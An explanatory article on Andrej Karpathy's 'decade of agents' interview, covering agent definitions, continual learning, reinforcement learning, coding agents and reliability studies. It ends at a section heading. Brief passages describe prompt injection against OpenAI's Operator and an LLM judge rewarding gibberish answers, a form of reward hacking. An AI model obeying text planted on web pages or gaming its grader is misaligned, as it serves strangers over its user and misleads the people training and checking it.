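# Andrej Karpathy's "decade of agents" and his claim that the intelligence explosion is already under way

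## The "year of agents" and Karpathy's reply to it

Andrej Karpathy is a computer scientist and teacher of machine learning. He was on the founding team of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and later directed AI at Tesla. On 17 October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a long interview with him, and people have argued since about two of his claims. The first was that AI agents able to do an employee's job were about ten years away. The second was that the "intelligence explosion", which most people who use the phrase place in the future, had been under way for decades, and that AI would continue the existing economic growth of about 2 percent a year rather than speed it up. The second claim is the odder one, because growth that continues at the same rate doesn't look much like an explosion.

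Karpathy came to neural networks at the University of Toronto, where Geoffrey Hinton was working on them when few others in AI were. He earned his doctorate at Stanford, where he taught CS231n, a course on neural networks for images, and joined OpenAI at its start in 2015. From 2017 to 2022 he led the Tesla group that built the neural networks for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk from June 2025, he recalled that as the network in the car improved, his team deleted more and more of the hand-written code around it. He went back to OpenAI for about a year and left in early 2024 to work on teaching. By the time of the interview he had a company for this, Eureka Labs, and had just released nanochat, a small working copy of a ChatGPT-style system, which daily.dev describes as a way for developers to learn how such systems work from the ground up.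 He has since moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

### Language models, agents and explosions

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program that runs underneath ChatGPT, is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers tune the weights until the network is good at predicting which fragment of text comes next. Meta used about 15 trillion fragments to train its Llama 3 model. Karpathy thinks this process yields two separate things, a store of knowledge and some general problem-solving ability. He calls the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the internet. Whatever the user types or the program fetches goes into the context window, which he likens to working memory.

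A model's weights stay fixed after training and its context window starts empty each session, so it does not learn a job by doing it. In the June talk, Karpathy compared this to anterograde amnesia. A new colleague learns how an organisation works and builds up expertise over months, which an LLM cannot do by itself. People in the field call this missing ability continual learning.

People use "agent" to mean different things. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defined agents as systems that work without supervision. The user sets a task, and they "go off and do it". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog on these tools, recorded that definition in *Introducing Operator* (Willison, 2025) and called the term notoriously vague. He prefers a narrower, more technical meaning, a model that runs tools in a loop until it has finished a job. Karpathy's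 definition is the most demanding of the three. He means something "like an employee or an intern that you would hire", and his test is whether a manager would give it work that now goes to a person. A program can easily meet Willison's definition and completely fail Karpathy's test, which accounts for a good part of the disagreement over whether 2025 was the "year of agents".

The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Fortune (2026) describes the version now common among people who worry about AI safety, in which a system repeatedly improves its own code and training ("recursive self-improvement")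 until it surpasses human abilities and escapes human control. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a "hard" takeoff is a sudden one. Karpathy uses "intelligence explosion" much more broadly than Good did, for the whole long history of automation.

### The promise for 2025

OpenAI's leaders made the promise several times in January 2025. Early in the month Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that they might materially change what companies produce. Others who took up the idea tended to drop the "may". Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said at Davos on 21 January that 2025 would be the year in which ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". Two days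 later OpenAI released its first agent, Operator. That evening Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted on X that "2025 is the year of agents" (reproduced in The Current, an AI newsletter).

Operator was a modest basis for declaring a "year of agents". OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a "research preview" of an agent with its own web browser, which looks at a page and then types, clicks and scrolls. Subscribers paid $200 a month for access. Willison noted that it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, and that in the demonstration OpenAI's own staff took over to enter credit card details. OpenAI said the underlying model did best on short, repeatable tasks and struggled with slideshows and calendars. It was also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks a model into following a stranger's instructions, and OpenAI had added a second model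 to watch for this. One early user found that Operator froze because a page on a joke-picture site contained the words "I can assist with any user request". Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that every task in the demonstrations was already easy to do without an agent.

The slogan still spread to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and to executives at the software company Salesforce. Some people close to the technology doubted it early on. At a 2025 conference for AI engineers, Shawn Wang, who writes as swyx, listed Brockman, Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the slogan's promoters. According to AI Engineer's published summary, he warned that forecasters often confuse what they want with what will happen.

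Altman kept making larger claims. In February he asked his readers to imagine a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things, but a company could run a thousand of them, or a million. In June he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that 2025 had already brought agents capable of real cognitive work. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Like Karpathy four months later, Altman described one smooth curve that feels manageable to the people living on it. They disagreed about the slope, because Altman expected that if AI could do a decade's research in a year, the rate of progress would become "quite different".

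### Where the "decade of agents" came from

Karpathy had tried to build something like Operator nine years earlier. In 2016, OpenAI was putting much of its effort into reinforcement learning on games, where a program tries actions, receives a reward when it scores, and is trained to repeat what it did beforehand. Karpathy doubted that games would ever lead to general intelligence. He wanted something closer to an accountant, a program that did useful work in the real digital world. He worked with Tim Shi and Jim Fan on a project named World of Bits, in which agents learned to use a keyboard and mouse on very simple web pages to book flights or order food.

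The project failed, and he has explained why more than once. An agent that starts out pressing keys and clicking at random will almost never complete a booking, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. In the interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that you would "burn a forest computing" and never get such a system off the ground. The agents of 2025 also click and type, but engineers train them on top of a language model that already has a rich internal picture of text and the world. Karpathy concludes that the field tried to build complete agents too early more than once, including in his own project.

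He drew that lesson well before the slogan existed. In a short talk to people who were building agents, he said that some technologies are easy to imagine and demonstrate but very hard to turn into products. His main example was self-driving cars, where a trip around the block makes a good demonstration but the product takes ten years. He put virtual reality in the same class and told his listeners to expect a decade of work on agents too. The fullest written account is *Karpathy最新Agent观点* ("Karpathy's latest views on agents"), a Chinese article by AI寒武纪 that circulated the talk in 2026 as if it were new. The talk is almost certainly from June 2023. Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!* summarises the same remarks and credits the recording to two posts on X, which can be dated to 24 June 2023 because X numbers its posts by time.

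The talk was a pep talk, as that second title suggests. Karpathy told the builders that they were at the front of the field, not the big laboratories. If someone published a new way to train a language model, he said, OpenAI had probably tried it two and a half years before and knew whether it worked. But a new paper on agents was news to OpenAI too, he said, because nobody there had spent five years working on agents in secret. He also suggested borrowing from neuroscience, for example by giving agents a searchable record of past events that would work like the hippocampus, the brain region that lays down memories. He gave ten years as an estimate of how long this exciting job would take.

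The earliest dated use of the phrase is in Karpathy's post on X of 23 January 2025, the day Operator launched. Global Advisors, a consultancy, quotes the line: "I think 2025-2035 is the decade of agents". He was answering the "year of agents" slogan, though perhaps not Brockman, since he told Patel in October that he was not sure who had said it. The post did not dismiss agents. He compared Operator to a humanoid robot, because both work through an interface made for people (a screen, keyboard and mouse for Operator, the human body for the robot), and he expected people to become supervisors of lower-level automation in both cases. He expected the digital version to come sooner, because flipping bits is easier than moving atoms. He named two obstacles: models had to handle images, video and sound together with text, and they had to cope with very long tasks. He expected people eventually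 to set up "organizations of Operators", which might run an entire company.

He repeated the phrase on 17 June 2025 in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students at a startup school run by the investment firm Y Combinator. He told them that calling 2025 the year of agents overstated things, that it was the decade of agents, and that people had to stay in the loop. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Wang (2025) pieced together the talk's contents from the audience's posts the same day.

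His practical advice there was to build software with what he called an autonomy slider, and his example was the code editor Cursor. At the lowest setting, the model completes the line the programmer is typing. Higher settings let it rewrite a selected passage, then a whole file, and finally change anything in the project. The programmer picks the setting to suit the difficulty of the task, and the editor marks additions in green and deletions in red so that a person can check the work quickly. On this view, an agent is one end of a scale along which people move gradually, rather than a new kind of worker who arrives in a given year.

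Karpathy spoke of a decade in June 2023 and again said about a decade in the 2025 interview, when ten years counted from the earlier talk would have had less than eight left. In 2023 he was talking about a class of problems and named no date, so it would be unfair to call his remark a missed forecast. He told Patel that the figure was an intuition, averaged over some 15 years of watching other people's predictions turn out well or badly.

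### The interview and its reception

The agents people used in the autumn of 2025 were mostly for programming. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let a model read a project's files, change them, run the result and try again when something broke. Karpathy told Patel that he used both every day and found them "extremely impressive". He said they were very good at boilerplate, the routine code that appears all over the internet, but of little use on nanochat, which he had written in an unusual way. When he said a moment later that agents "just don't work", he was explaining why Patel did not already give them his employees' jobs.

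Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he responded to Karpathy. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) kept that view while agreeing with Karpathy, because he saw that the two claims concerned different kinds of agent. He wrote that agents that could replace a person and learn on the job were plainly not coming in 2025, but that good coding agents "are here already".

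Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that the "year of agents" slogan was premature, and found it confusing even for coding, but said that 2026 might deserve it. A decade seemed to him "an eternity". He thought agents outside programming were held back mostly by a lack of context and trouble with particular tasks such as operating a computer, and that much of this looked quickly solvable. Ten years made sense to him only if Karpathy's bar for an agent was in effect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defines as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better.

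Press coverage often confused agents with AGI, and Patel encouraged this with a title that put AGI a decade away, although Karpathy's opening answer was about agents. Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, wrote in Fortune on 20 October for readers afraid of losing their jobs. The headline said it would be a decade "before they even work", which leaves out the tools Karpathy used daily. The next day, also in Fortune, Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, treated the interview as a threat to the investment boom. She quoted Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a prediction-market aggregator, saying that if the interview did not burst the bubble, nothing would. John Coogan, a podcast host, wrote of "whiplash" in the technology world, because Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had called language models a dead end a few weeks before.

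Roytburg also listed the forecasts that made Karpathy's ten years sound pessimistic. Altman expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. Elon Musk had said AGI would come that year or the next, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested 2026 or 2027 for systems "better than almost all humans at almost all things". Karpathy called his own forecast five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but in a post on X a little later he argued that AGI within a decade should count as a "very bullish" forecast.

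Other reporters compared his estimate with what companies had been selling. Holmes (2025), in *A Reality Check on Agents*, counted roughly seven types of office agent that Salesforce, Microsoft, SAP and others had pitched since January for work such as coding, finance and sales. He wrote that truly autonomous agents had not arrived and that technology executives were now telling their customers to expect less. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away*, came closer to Karpathy's meaning than Fortune had, because they added the word "great". A year after Altman's blog post, Palazzolo and Muppidi treated his prediction as a failure in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* By then Karpathy was becoming more optimistic about coding agents. In January 2026, The Decoder reported, he wrote that they had crossed "some kind of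 threshold of coherence" in December.

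## Why Karpathy put capable agents ten years away

When Patel asked what would take a decade, Karpathy answered with his hiring test, which does not depend on how a program works inside. A month earlier, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) had settled on a looser definition, a model that runs tools in a loop. Claude Code already met that definition. Karpathy's test is whether a program can fill a role, and that requires continual learning, because an employer expects an intern to remember on Tuesday what someone explained on Monday.

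Karpathy expected jobs to pass the test gradually and at different times. He would watch call centres first, because the calls are similar, last minutes, involve one customer and one database, and are entirely digital. Even there, he expected AI to take about 80 percent of the calls and hand the rest to people, each of whom might supervise five AI systems. He said most jobs are a lot harder than call-centre work.

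Karpathy said the 2025 agents lacked intelligence, handled images and sound poorly, could not use a computer the way a person does, and did not remember what people told them. Much of the interview's first hour was about why these faults are hard to fix.

### Learning on the job

Patel knew the memory problem from his own work. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools to tidy his transcripts, pick out clips and help him write. He concluded that large companies had not rebuilt their work around LLMs because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of them, not because their managers were stodgy. The experience lengthened his forecasts.

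An LLM can hold information in its weights or in its context window, and Patel compared how much each stores. The weights of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits for each token (a fragment of text) in its training data. In the context window, the program stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, some 35 million times as much. That comparison overstates the context window's advantage, because the program computes those 320 kilobytes from the weights and the token, which itself takes fewer than 20 bits to write down. Mowshowitz objected that most training tokens carry little new information, so the compression may lose less than it seems to. Still, an LLM's answer to a question about a book is roughly right from memory and much better when the relevant chapter is pasted in.

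Karpathy thinks people build up a context window while awake and lose it overnight, when some process distils the day into the brain's weights. An LLM has no such phase. He sketched a possible substitute, in which the system would review the day's events, write practice material about them, and train on it. It might store the result as a small set of extra weights for each user, a technique called LoRA, and leave the main network unchanged.

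The obvious way to build this is to train a model on its own reflections, but that runs into a fault Karpathy calls collapse. ChatGPT, he said, has only about three jokes. If an LLM reflects on a chapter ten times, each reflection looks fine, but all ten are nearly the same. Continued training on them narrows the range further and makes the model worse. Engineers could push the model towards more variety, but it may then drift into rare words or a language of its own. He suspected that the laboratories had put little effort into fixing collapse because most of the work people want from models does not need variety.

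Patel suggested that continual learning might emerge without anyone designing it if engineers trained a model across many sessions and rewarded it for using what it had met earlier. Karpathy was not persuaded, because each new session still starts with an empty context window. Mowshowitz doubted that continual learning was a separate ability. He cited Dario Amodei's argument that everything a worker needs to know can in theory go into the context window, and he thought people had made remarkably little effort to imitate memory this way. A reader replied under his article with an example from the video game Mario. A player who dies at the first enemy soon jumps over it without thinking and does the same with new enemies, the reader argued, whereas a model with a long context must look up the lesson before every move.

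The hiring test helps settle part of this disagreement, because an employer cares whether the work improves, regardless of where the lesson is stored. Good notes and a long context could be enough for work that is mostly looking things up. They help less when the work requires a skill that is hard to write down, as Patel's editing tasks seem to.

### Screens and slides

Karpathy said less about computer use and multimodality (handling images, sound and video together with text), but he compared programming with making slides. Programming suits LLMs because programmers have always worked in text and have spent decades building tools that an agent can use, such as the "diff", which shows exactly which lines a change added or removed. Slides are made of small pictures arranged in space, and no standard tool shows the user what an agent changed in them, so someone has to build that tool first.

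On this account, the obstacle is partly the software around the model, which people can fix. Patel did not think this explained enough, because models still handled his transcripts badly even though the work was entirely text. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get models to write good flashcard prompts by using worked examples in the context, extra training and document retrieval, but none of the results satisfied him. Karpathy granted the point and suggested that code is more structured than prose, but admitted that he had no very good answer.

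Mowshowitz repeatedly called such failures a "skill issue", meaning that users had not yet learned how to get the models to do the work. His example was accounting, where he thought existing models could already do much of the job. That explanation may hold for accounting, but it fits Matuschak less well, since he had already tried the usual remedies. Patel's examples could reflect weak judgement in the models, which better screens and tools would not fix.

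### Too much memory

Karpathy thinks the internet text that models memorise gets in their way, and his evidence came from nanochat. He trained it on eight graphics chips, which must regularly combine their results. Most programmers handle this with Distributed Data Parallel, a standard component of the PyTorch library, but Karpathy wrote a short routine of his own. The coding models kept trying to add the standard component because almost every similar program on the internet has it.

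Karpathy would like to separate the general problem-solving part of a model, or "cognitive core", from its store of facts. The core would contain methods of thought and the idea of an experiment, and it would look up facts. He argued that people are poor at memorising, which forces them to find patterns. A model can recite a string of random characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after a single reading.

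Karpathy guessed that a core of about a billion parameters would be enough, when the largest models had around a trillion. He thought much of that size went into compressing rubbish. A random document from a training set is more likely to be stock tickers and symbols than anything like a newspaper article. He would use capable models to clean the data first and then train a small model to copy a larger one. Patel thought even a billion sounded high, since OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model already outdid the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion parameters.

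Mowshowitz predicted that the hypothesis would prove wrong. He argued that knowledge is hard to separate from intelligence, and that someone equally clever who knew far less would in effect be rather dumb. One of his readers made a better case for Karpathy's view than Karpathy had. When engineers train a model on problems with known answers, the easiest way for it to score well is to recall the answers from its training text. A model that could not recall them would have to learn to work them out. This argument is about what training rewards, so it can be true even if knowledge helps a finished model. The nanochat failure supports only the narrower conclusion that the models could not set aside a strong habit when the code in front of them called for something else.

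### Supervision through a straw

Reinforcement learning is now a late stage of LLM training. Karpathy called it "terrible", but said that everything before it was much worse. In his example, a model makes about a hundred attempts at one maths problem, and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong steps.

Some arithmetic shows both what is wrong with this and why it works at all. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the program weights every token in the attempt by its score minus the average score. With three successes in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.03, so tokens in right attempts get a weight of 0.97 and tokens in wrong ones get −0.03. If a useless step turns up in the same share of right and wrong attempts, its weights cancel exactly, so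 the method is correct on average. But if the useless step occurs in only one right attempt and no wrong ones, it gets the same 0.97 as the decisive step, and it takes many more attempts to average out this error.

Karpathy calls the waste in reinforcement learning "sucking supervision through a straw". The model may produce a minute of reasoning, and the trainer gets back only a verdict of right or wrong. At a success rate of 3 percent, each verdict carries about 0.2 bits of information, so a hundred attempts yield fewer than 20 bits. He said a person would never make a hundred attempts, and would afterwards review which parts had gone well. He doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for thinking, as opposed to physical skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. Mowshowitz disagreed, because he predicts people's behaviour better when he assumes that they do.

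Engineers could instead grade each step, an approach called process supervision, but half-finished solutions are not easy to check the way final answers are. Laboratories have tried using a second LLM as the judge. Karpathy described a case in which the scores suddenly jumped to perfect because the judge gave full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Engineers can train the judge to treat that string as a bad answer, but the new judge will have other blind spots. Karpathy thought that training a model against an LLM judge might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

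Karpathy has written more favorably about reinforcement learning elsewhere. In The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, he expects its use to "continue to grow substantially", but argues that the real breakthroughs need ways of learning that nobody has yet properly invented. One candidate he mentions is "system prompt learning", in which a model would store its lessons as text instead of changing its weights. Two months after the interview, in a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), he credited reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks with producing strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. His complaint about the method is best read as a reason to expect that the field needs further inventions, but it gives little reason to expect progress to stop without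 them.

### Where the ten years came from

Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on intuition and did not add up separate estimates for each missing ability. When Patel said he could not tell whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years, Karpathy replied that the problems were tractable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". His time at Tesla, where the final improvements in reliability took years, also shaped that feeling.

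Two of Karpathy's remarks in the interview allow a rough check of the ten-year figure. He said the way LLMs learn needed perhaps three, four or five more major updates. He also said that the previous update, training models to imitate good human answers, had taken two to three years of work before reinforcement learning came along. At that pace, three to five more would take 6 to 15 years, and ten is near the middle of that range. Karpathy did not make this calculation, and it assumes that the updates arrive one at a time and that each takes as long as the last.

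In a post on X after the interview, quoted by Mowshowitz, Karpathy called his timelines "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what one would hear at a San Francisco AI house party or read on Twitter, but "quite optimistic" compared with a rising tide of AI deniers and sceptics. The multiple fits only some of the public forecasts that Roytburg compared with it. Dividing ten years by five to ten gives one to two years, which is close to Musk's and Amodei's dates, but Altman's date was about half as far away as Karpathy's. Mowshowitz did the same division, joked that the house parties must be crazy, and put his own circle's expectations at 4 to 10 years.

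In the post, Karpathy gave AGI the same ten years he had given agents in the interview. That is reasonable if an agent must be able to replace an employee, because a program that could replace employees in any job would nearly meet his definition of AGI, at least for work done at a computer.

### A digit reader from 1989

Patel asked whether AI in ten years would still be something like the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. Karpathy answered with what he called "translation invariance in time", borrowing a term from physics and mathematics for a rule that stays the same when the starting point moves. He guesses how different AI will look in ten years from how different it was ten years ago. In 2015 the main networks were convolutional ones, built for images, and nobody had invented the transformer. But people were already training large neural networks by gradient descent,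 adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. He expects people to still be doing that in 2035, with bigger networks and different details.

He had tested the idea in 2022 by rebuilding a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues made in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network was tiny, with 9,760 parameters, and was trained on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Those images seem to be lost, so he made substitutes from a later collection. The original network took three days to train on a workstation, and Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. He then improved the copy with methods developed over the following 33 years.

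| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 1989 result | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rebuild, 1989 methods | 82 | 4.09% |
| 1989 methods, about 7 times the data | 54 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, original amount of data | 32 | 1.59% |
| Modern methods, about 7 times the data | 24 | 1.25% |

Later methods cut the errors by about 60 percent, which Karpathy rounded to half in the interview. Most of that reduction came from two ways to limit overfitting (learning the training examples too exactly). One shifts the images by a pixel to create new examples, and the other, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both needed longer training, which ended up nearly four times as long and would have stretched LeCun's three days to almost twelve. Karpathy then began to run out of easy improvements, and he expected to need a larger network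 and a bigger computer to go much further.

Patel was surprised that three decades of ideas had only halved the error, but Karpathy thought that half was a lot. He was struck that data, hardware, software and algorithms all had to improve together and that none of them dominated. He expected the same in future, "everything plus 20%". However, the experiment probably understates the value of ideas, because several important inventions since 1989 help only in networks much larger than the one it used.

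### Mowshowitz's two replies

Mowshowitz denied that progress requires every ingredient to improve at once, arguing that more of one can make up for a shortage of another. He proposed a thought experiment in which one factor, such as the network design or the optimiser, stays as it was for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, while everything else gets today's techniques and budgets. He did not say what the result would be, but clearly expected something far better than GPT-3.

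Karpathy's figures partly support Mowshowitz. Using seven times the data with the 1989 methods removed a third of the mistakes, and using modern methods with no extra data removed more. Once the modern methods were in place, though, the extra data removed only eight more mistakes, compared with 28 before. So one factor can substitute for another, but with shrinking returns. This weakens Karpathy's claim that everything must improve together, but it affects the ten-year estimate less than Mowshowitz's tone implies, because the labs were already increasing all the factors at once.

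Mowshowitz's deeper objection was that it is "rather crazy" to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025, because investment had become huge and AI was already speeding up work on AI. Karpathy had used translation invariance to answer a question about the design of future systems, where it is a sensible guide, but it is little help in predicting speed. Mowshowitz was still right to suspect that Karpathy was applying the idea to the rate of progress, because "everything plus 20%" describes a steady pace and the ten-year figure rests on the feel of the past 15 years. There is no obvious reason for a rule drawn from years of modest spending to hold when spending is enormous.

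Even if the next decade repeated the last one, AI would advance a great deal. In the last decade, it went from image classifiers, each trained for a single task, to programs that write working software. If Karpathy's rule were applied to abilities instead of network designs, ten years would look like plenty of time to close some of the gaps he listed.

Mowshowitz also appealed to the shrinking gaps between milestones across the whole history of life, from billions of years for multicellular organisms to a few years between the first useful general AI and systems superhuman in many domains. This argument is weaker, because people listing milestones tend to choose more of them near the present, so the gaps shrink whether or not anything speeds up. The recent record supports him better. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t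 overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Karpathy had distrusted fast forecasts because he had seen so many fail, but that lesson was misleading for this period.

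Eighteen months of fast progress do not show when an agent will pass the hiring test, and informed people still disagree by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the "AI 2027" scenario, expects superintelligence in 2027. The forecaster Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation, five years later than Karpathy's decade implies. Yet he also sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Karpathy gave no such range with his ten-year estimate.

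## Unreliable output: "slop" and the march of nines

Karpathy had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat when Patel interviewed him, and the work had made him more doubtful about agents. The program is about 8,000 lines long, and its code had to be compact and precisely arranged because he meant it for teaching. He had posted on X that coding models helped him very little with it, and Patel asked him why.

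Some programmers refuse to use LLMs at all, which Karpathy thought was probably a mistake by then. Others describe a whole job in English and let an agent write the code, which people call "vibe coding". Karpathy mostly worked in between, with autocomplete, the lowest setting on his autonomy slider. He could show the model exactly what he wanted by placing the cursor where the code belonged and typing a few letters, which took much less typing than an English description.

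On nanochat, the agents pushed for the standard PyTorch component that Karpathy had deliberately left out, added error handling everywhere as if this were commercial software, and used outdated functions. The code grew longer and harder to follow, a serious fault in a program meant for teaching. Karpathy could clean up after them, but he judged the result "not net useful".

Karpathy did give agents some of the work on nanochat. They wrote part of the code that produces its report, which was routine, and a mistake there would have done little harm. They also helped him rewrite the tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments, in Rust, a fast programming language he was still learning. He already had tests and a Python version that he fully understood, so he could check whether the new one behaved correctly.

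Karpathy used the word "slop" a few minutes later, after Patel asked why a model could not add a technique already in published papers. Karpathy said that models know such techniques but cannot fit them into a particular program with its own style and assumptions. He then complained that the industry was "trying to pretend like this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop." He guessed that fundraising might be the reason. Moments later he called the models amazing, and he had just praised the answers that GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, gave when he pasted in the whole project. So "slop" referred to code that agents write by themselves and to the industry's boasts about it, not to language models in general.

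Elsewhere in the interview, he used "slop" for work that looks very good even though the model does not really know what it is doing. Fortune (2026) published an example the following March, in which a reporter asked Claude Code for a simple business strategy game. The game looked great, but he then noticed that its rules made no sense.

### Why nanochat lengthened his timelines

Patel pointed out that most stories of a fast intelligence explosion depend on AI taking over AI research. People imagine a thousand or a million copies of Karpathy in a laboratory, looking for small improvements to the next model's design. Karpathy agreed that his timelines were longer because models are "not very good at code that has never been written before", which AI researchers spend much of their time writing.

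Mowshowitz suspected that Karpathy judged slop by unusually high standards and worked on problems that were unusually hard for models, but he still counted the episode as evidence for longer timelines. He distinguished agents that write large blocks of code from models that answer questions and help find bugs. He thought the latter could speed up AI research a good deal without setting off a runaway loop.

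Karpathy's experience with nanochat supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Nanochat arranged known techniques in an unusual way, so it tested whether a model could work with unfamiliar code and hardly tested whether it could invent anything. Researchers also write a lot of ordinary code around each new idea to run experiments and plot the results, and agents were already good at that. The evidence also became outdated quickly, since Karpathy was praising coding agents within about two months.

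### Trials with working programmers

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had already tested whether AI tools help experts on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who maintain large, well-known open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, usually of two hours or less, and estimated how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job. The programmers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 jobs, mostly using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

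| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| The programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They slowed down more on the jobs they knew best. When they could use AI, they also wrote 47 percent more lines of code relative to the job's expected length. That resembles the bloat Karpathy complained about, although Becker and colleagues could not tell whether it contributed to the slowdown. They thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, which fits Karpathy's good experience with Rust.

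The trial was small, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. Its most lasting result may be that, even after finishing, the programmers thought they had worked faster when they had been slower.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten programmers returning from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered the data unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially at the new pay rate of $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without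 it.

In METR's (2026) May survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

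AI tools were therefore probably saving experienced programmers time by early 2026, but nobody had a good measure of how much. A study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff suggests that much of the extra code does not become finished software. According to Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, they followed 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that agents raised coding activity by 180 percent but product releases by only 30 percent. The agents had no noticeable effect on how much people used the resulting apps. Some of the extra code may be slop, but some may take longer to show benefits.

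### Whether agents can repeat a success

An employer also wants to know whether an agent that did a job well once will do it well again. Most benchmarks don't measure this, because they run each task once and report an average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. The oldest model dated from early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from GAIA, which contains research and file-handling problems for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service.

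The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the model succeeded, and these scores are averaged over all tasks. A model that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, while four out of five gives 0.36 and three out of five gives 0.04. Consistency stayed low for every model. Overall reliability, which also counted how well models coped with disturbances and judged their own chances of being right, rose moderately on τ-bench in two years and barely on GAIA. The newer models became better at judging their own chances, and they made fewer errors that break rules, such as charging a customer the wrong amount.

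The consistency measure makes the stagnation look worse than it is, because a model that fails a task every time also scores a perfect 1. If its successor solves that task three times out of five, the score drops to 0.04. Most people would still prefer the successor, so consistency alone cannot show whether agents are getting more useful.

A simpler comparison avoids the problem by counting the tasks a model solves at least once and the tasks it solves every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 21 of the 48 tasks in the "go" group at least once in three attempts, and 14 of them all three times. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23 at least once and 14 every time. So each agent failed at least once on a third or more of the tasks it had solved. On 18 harder tasks in the "divert" group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task all three times.

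### The arithmetic of nines

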